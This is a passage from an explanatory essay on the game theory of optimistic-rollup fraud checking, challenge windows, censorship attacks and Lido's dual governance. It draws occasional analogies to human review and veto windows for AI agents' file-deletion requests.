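Let p be the probability that the proposer cheats. Checking earns the checker pR − C on average, and not checking earns 0. These are equal when

p = C/R.

The deposit S appears only in the first formula, so a larger deposit reduces checking but doesn't change how often the proposer cheats.

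Suppose that successful cheating is worth $900,000, a check costs $10, and the reward for catching a cheater is $50,000. With a deposit of $100,000, the checker checks 90% of claims and the proposer cheats on one in 5,000, so one claim in 50,000 is false and unchecked. If the rollup raises the deposit to $900,000, the proposer still cheats on one claim in 5,000, but the checker checks only half of all claims. The larger deposit therefore makes successful fraud five times as common, at one claim in 10,000.

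A larger deposit would deter cheating if the checker kept checking as often. But with less cheating to find, checking would cost more than it earned, so the checker would check less often until cheating was worth the risk again.

The result depends on keeping the reward fixed. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the checker receives the cheater's deposit, so a larger deposit also means a larger reward and less cheating. They note that real systems pay out only part of the deposit and destroy the rest, because otherwise cheaters could challenge their own claims and get all their money back. A larger deposit still reduces cheating when the checker receives a fixed share of it. If that share is half in the example, raising the deposit to $900,000 makes the reward $450,000. The proposer then cheats on one claim in 45,000, and one claim in 90,000 is a successful fraud.

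The example also assumes that both sides care only about money and know what the other stands to gain, that a check always finds cheating, and that the checker loses nothing when cheating goes unnoticed. The last assumption is often wrong, because a checker may have their own money on the rollup. If missed cheating costs the checker L, the cheating rate falls to C/(R + L). If L is $50,000, the rate in the original example falls from one claim in 5,000 to one in 10,000.

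Honest mistakes can be worse than cheating, because a proposer makes them no matter how often the checker checks. If a software bug makes one claim in 10,000 wrong, each check costs $10 and earns $5 on average, so a checker who cares only about money never checks and every mistake goes through. An AI agent that misjudges which files people need is more like the bug than the cheater.

### Why more checkers may not mean more checking

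Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem in this model. Mamageishvili and Felten give an example in which cheating is worth $1 billion, the deposit is $1 million and a check costs $1. A single checker checks 99.9% of claims. With twelve checkers, each checks only about 44%, and the probability that at least one checks a given claim is still 99.9%. The proposer also cheats nearly six times as often, because checkers may have to share the reward, so checking is worthwhile for them only if cheating is more common.

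Adding a second reviewer for an AI agent's requests could disappoint for a similar reason, if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there.

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) argued that miners, who add new blocks of transactions to a blockchain, can have good financial reasons to accept other people's blocks without checking them. They called this problem the "verifier's dilemma". Rollup checkers face the same temptation. Lee (2025) estimates in *Looking for Attention* that running the necessary computer costs roughly $200 to $600 a month. At the higher figure, someone who checked every claim for five years and found nothing wrong would have spent $36,000 and earned no rewards.

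The dilemma may be less serious in practice. *It Takes Two* (2024) notes that this problem doesn't appear to have seriously undermined the security of Bitcoin or Ethereum, but treats it as a bigger threat to other systems. Mamageishvili and Felten also expect rollups to be safer in practice than in their model, since some people check claims for the public good or to protect their reputation.

### Paying people to prove they looked

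Mamageishvili and Felten propose making checkers regularly prove they have done the work, even when every claim is correct. For each claim, a checker would combine the correct result with a secret key to produce an effectively random number. If the number fell below a threshold, the checker would have to post a short message on Ethereum or lose their deposit. A checker who skipped the calculation wouldn't know whether they had to post a message.

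The threshold can be low. Suppose checking a claim costs $1, failing to post a required message costs $1,000, and the payment for posting just covers the cost of doing so. Checking every claim then saves money on average if more than one claim in 1,000 requires a message. The rollup would also have to pay checkers enough to make joining worthwhile.

The rollup could instead post some false claims itself, much as airports plant images of weapons in luggage scans. In the example with a $10 check and a $50,000 reward, the checker would check every claim if the rollup planted slightly more than one false claim in 5,000. The rewards would cost the rollup about $10 per claim on average, the same as a check.

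Lee suggests testing checkers at random. Ethereum would occasionally pick one, who would have to supply two values that combine to give the posted result. If checking costs $600 a month and failing a test costs $498, each checker needs a test about every 25 days, since that is how long it takes to save $498 by not checking. (Lee gives 75 days, which matches a cost of $200 a month.)

These schemes pay for proofs of work, and one person can supply several. An operator can do the calculation once and use it for many registered identities. Anchuri and colleagues examine when a rollup would get independent operators with one identity each. If the total reward doesn't fall as more identities join, the number of operators can be at most

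1 + 2d/c,

where c is the cost of running the computer and d is the cost of each identity. When d is small, an existing operator can add an identity for much less than a newcomer would spend to start checking.

For Arbitrum, c is an estimated $1 an hour and d an estimated $0.91, which allows only two operators. Requiring much more work for each proof raises the limit to 29. A reward that shrinks once there are too many identities could support 30 operators, but could also leave the rollup with 15 operators running two identities each. A company that uses three programs to review its AI agent has a similar problem if all three use the same language model, because they may make the same mistakes.

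A company could adapt the idea for human reviewers by occasionally asking a question that only someone who had read the notice could answer, such as which folder held most of the files. This would measure attention better than a click. But a reviewer can read a list of files and still not realise that deleting one would do harm, whereas a rollup checker who does the calculation knows whether the claim is right.

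### What an absence of challenges can show

There seems to be no full count of real challenges on the major rollups, although each challenge leaves a public record on Ethereum. A count of zero for the early years would mean little, because some rollups did not yet let users challenge claims. OP Mainnet, Optimism's main rollup, did not let users challenge false withdrawals until June 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). Base expected to open challenges to everyone in late October that year. Before then, only a central operator could post results.

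Even when the system works, it takes a long time to learn much from a lack of challenges. Suppose a rollup posts a claim every hour for two years and all 17,520 turn out to be correct. The true rate of false claims could still be as high as one in 5,800. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example with one checker, who would lose $100,000 by missing a fraud, the proposer cheats on about one claim in 1.1 million, or once every 125 years at one claim an hour.

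Owners would probably notice a successful fraud, because their money would be missing. So if a rollup has had neither thefts nor challenges, its proposers have probably been honest. But this record doesn't show that anyone was checking their claims, or that anyone would check next year. A few successful challenges would be better evidence of checking, though they would give less reason to trust the proposers.

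### Why the window lasts a week

Most of the week allowed for challenging a claim on Arbitrum is there in case somebody stops the challenge from reaching Ethereum. Checkers can find a false claim in less time. Arbitrum posts a new claim about every hour, so anyone who took a week to check each one would never keep up.

The worst case is an attacker who controls enough of Ethereum to decide which transactions it accepts. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* allows one day to detect the attack and five days for Ethereum's users to agree on and switch to a new version that penalises the attacker. That leaves one day to complete the challenge.

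A cheaper attack is to pay the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave the challenger's messages out. A longer window makes this more expensive, because the attacker has to keep paying while the challenger needs only a few messages to get through. Berger and colleagues work out how much more the attacker has to spend. Suppose the window contains T blocks, the challenger must get N messages accepted, at most one per block, and has a budget of D. The challenger can offer D/N in every block until enough messages get through. The attacker can let N − 1 of them pass but has to match the offer in all the other blocks. In the simplest version of the model, the attacker therefore needs a budget of at least

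D × (T − N + 1)/N.

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, or 50,400 a week. If a challenger needs to send 50 messages and has $10,000 to spend, an attacker needs about $10.1 million to prevent the challenge during a one-week window. With a one-day window, the attacker needs about $1.4 million.

This protection means users typically have to wait about a week to withdraw their money. Some experts think a shorter wait is safe enough. In its *Stage 1 update*, the rollup-rating site L2BEAT cut its minimum window from seven days to five for rollups at the middle of its three stages. It allowed one day for attacks based on payments and four for network delays, but did not account for attackers who control most of Ethereum. It kept the seven-day minimum for the highest stage, where it expects more protection. Most optimistic rollups still use about a week, according to Anchuri and colleagues.

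Veto windows for AI agents rarely allow extra time for delayed objections. If the chat service used for objections goes down for ten minutes, a reviewer may miss the entire window for stopping an agent from deleting files on a shared drive. The agent's software could pause the countdown whenever that service is down.

### A window that gets longer when people object

Lido, an Ethereum service, has a veto window whose length depends on how many people object. Its customers deposit ether to earn a return and receive tokens called stETH. A different group, the holders of a token called LDO, votes on changes to the service. They could approve a change that harms the customers, so in mid-2025 Lido gave stETH holders a way to object, called dual governance. LDO holders approved it in a vote that closed on 30 June, according to Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance* and The Block's *Lido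 DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*. Lido's *Governance Stack* describes it as in operation.

Customers object by locking up their stETH:

| Share of stETH locked | What happens to approved changes |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | They can take effect after the usual three days |
| 1% to 10% | They have to wait between 5 and 45 days, with a longer wait as more holders object |
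| 10% or more | They can't take effect until the objectors have withdrawn their money |

If the wait increases linearly between the two thresholds, objections from holders of 4% of stETH would delay a change by about 18 days. This is a clever way to handle low response rates, because the few people who read every proposal can give everyone else more time to read it, even though they can't block it alone.

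Lido calls the last stage a "rage quit". The change can still take effect once the objectors have left. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes a hypothetical takeover in which a large LDO holder proposes a change that endangers customers' tokens. The customers lock up enough stETH to delay the change and leave if the LDO holders refuse to drop it. Customers who never noticed the proposal would still have tokens in Lido when the change took effect.

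The agent on the shared drive could use a similar rule. One objection might extend its ten-minute window to a day, giving colleagues time to look through the list or copy the files they wanted to keep.

Objecting to a Lido proposal can delay an objector's own withdrawal, though. Customers who have already asked to withdraw can object by locking up their claim to the money instead of stETH, but after a rage quit they may have to wait another 60 to 180 days for it, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*. As with class actions, each objector bears a burden for a benefit that everyone shares. A large holder could also delay good changes, including urgent repairs, by locking up 1% of all stETH.

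The extension also can't help if too few people notice the proposal. Lido turns the background of its governance website yellow once objections reach 0.3% of stETH, but only visitors to the site will see it. The change can still go ahead unless customers who together hold 1% of all stETH object within the first three days.
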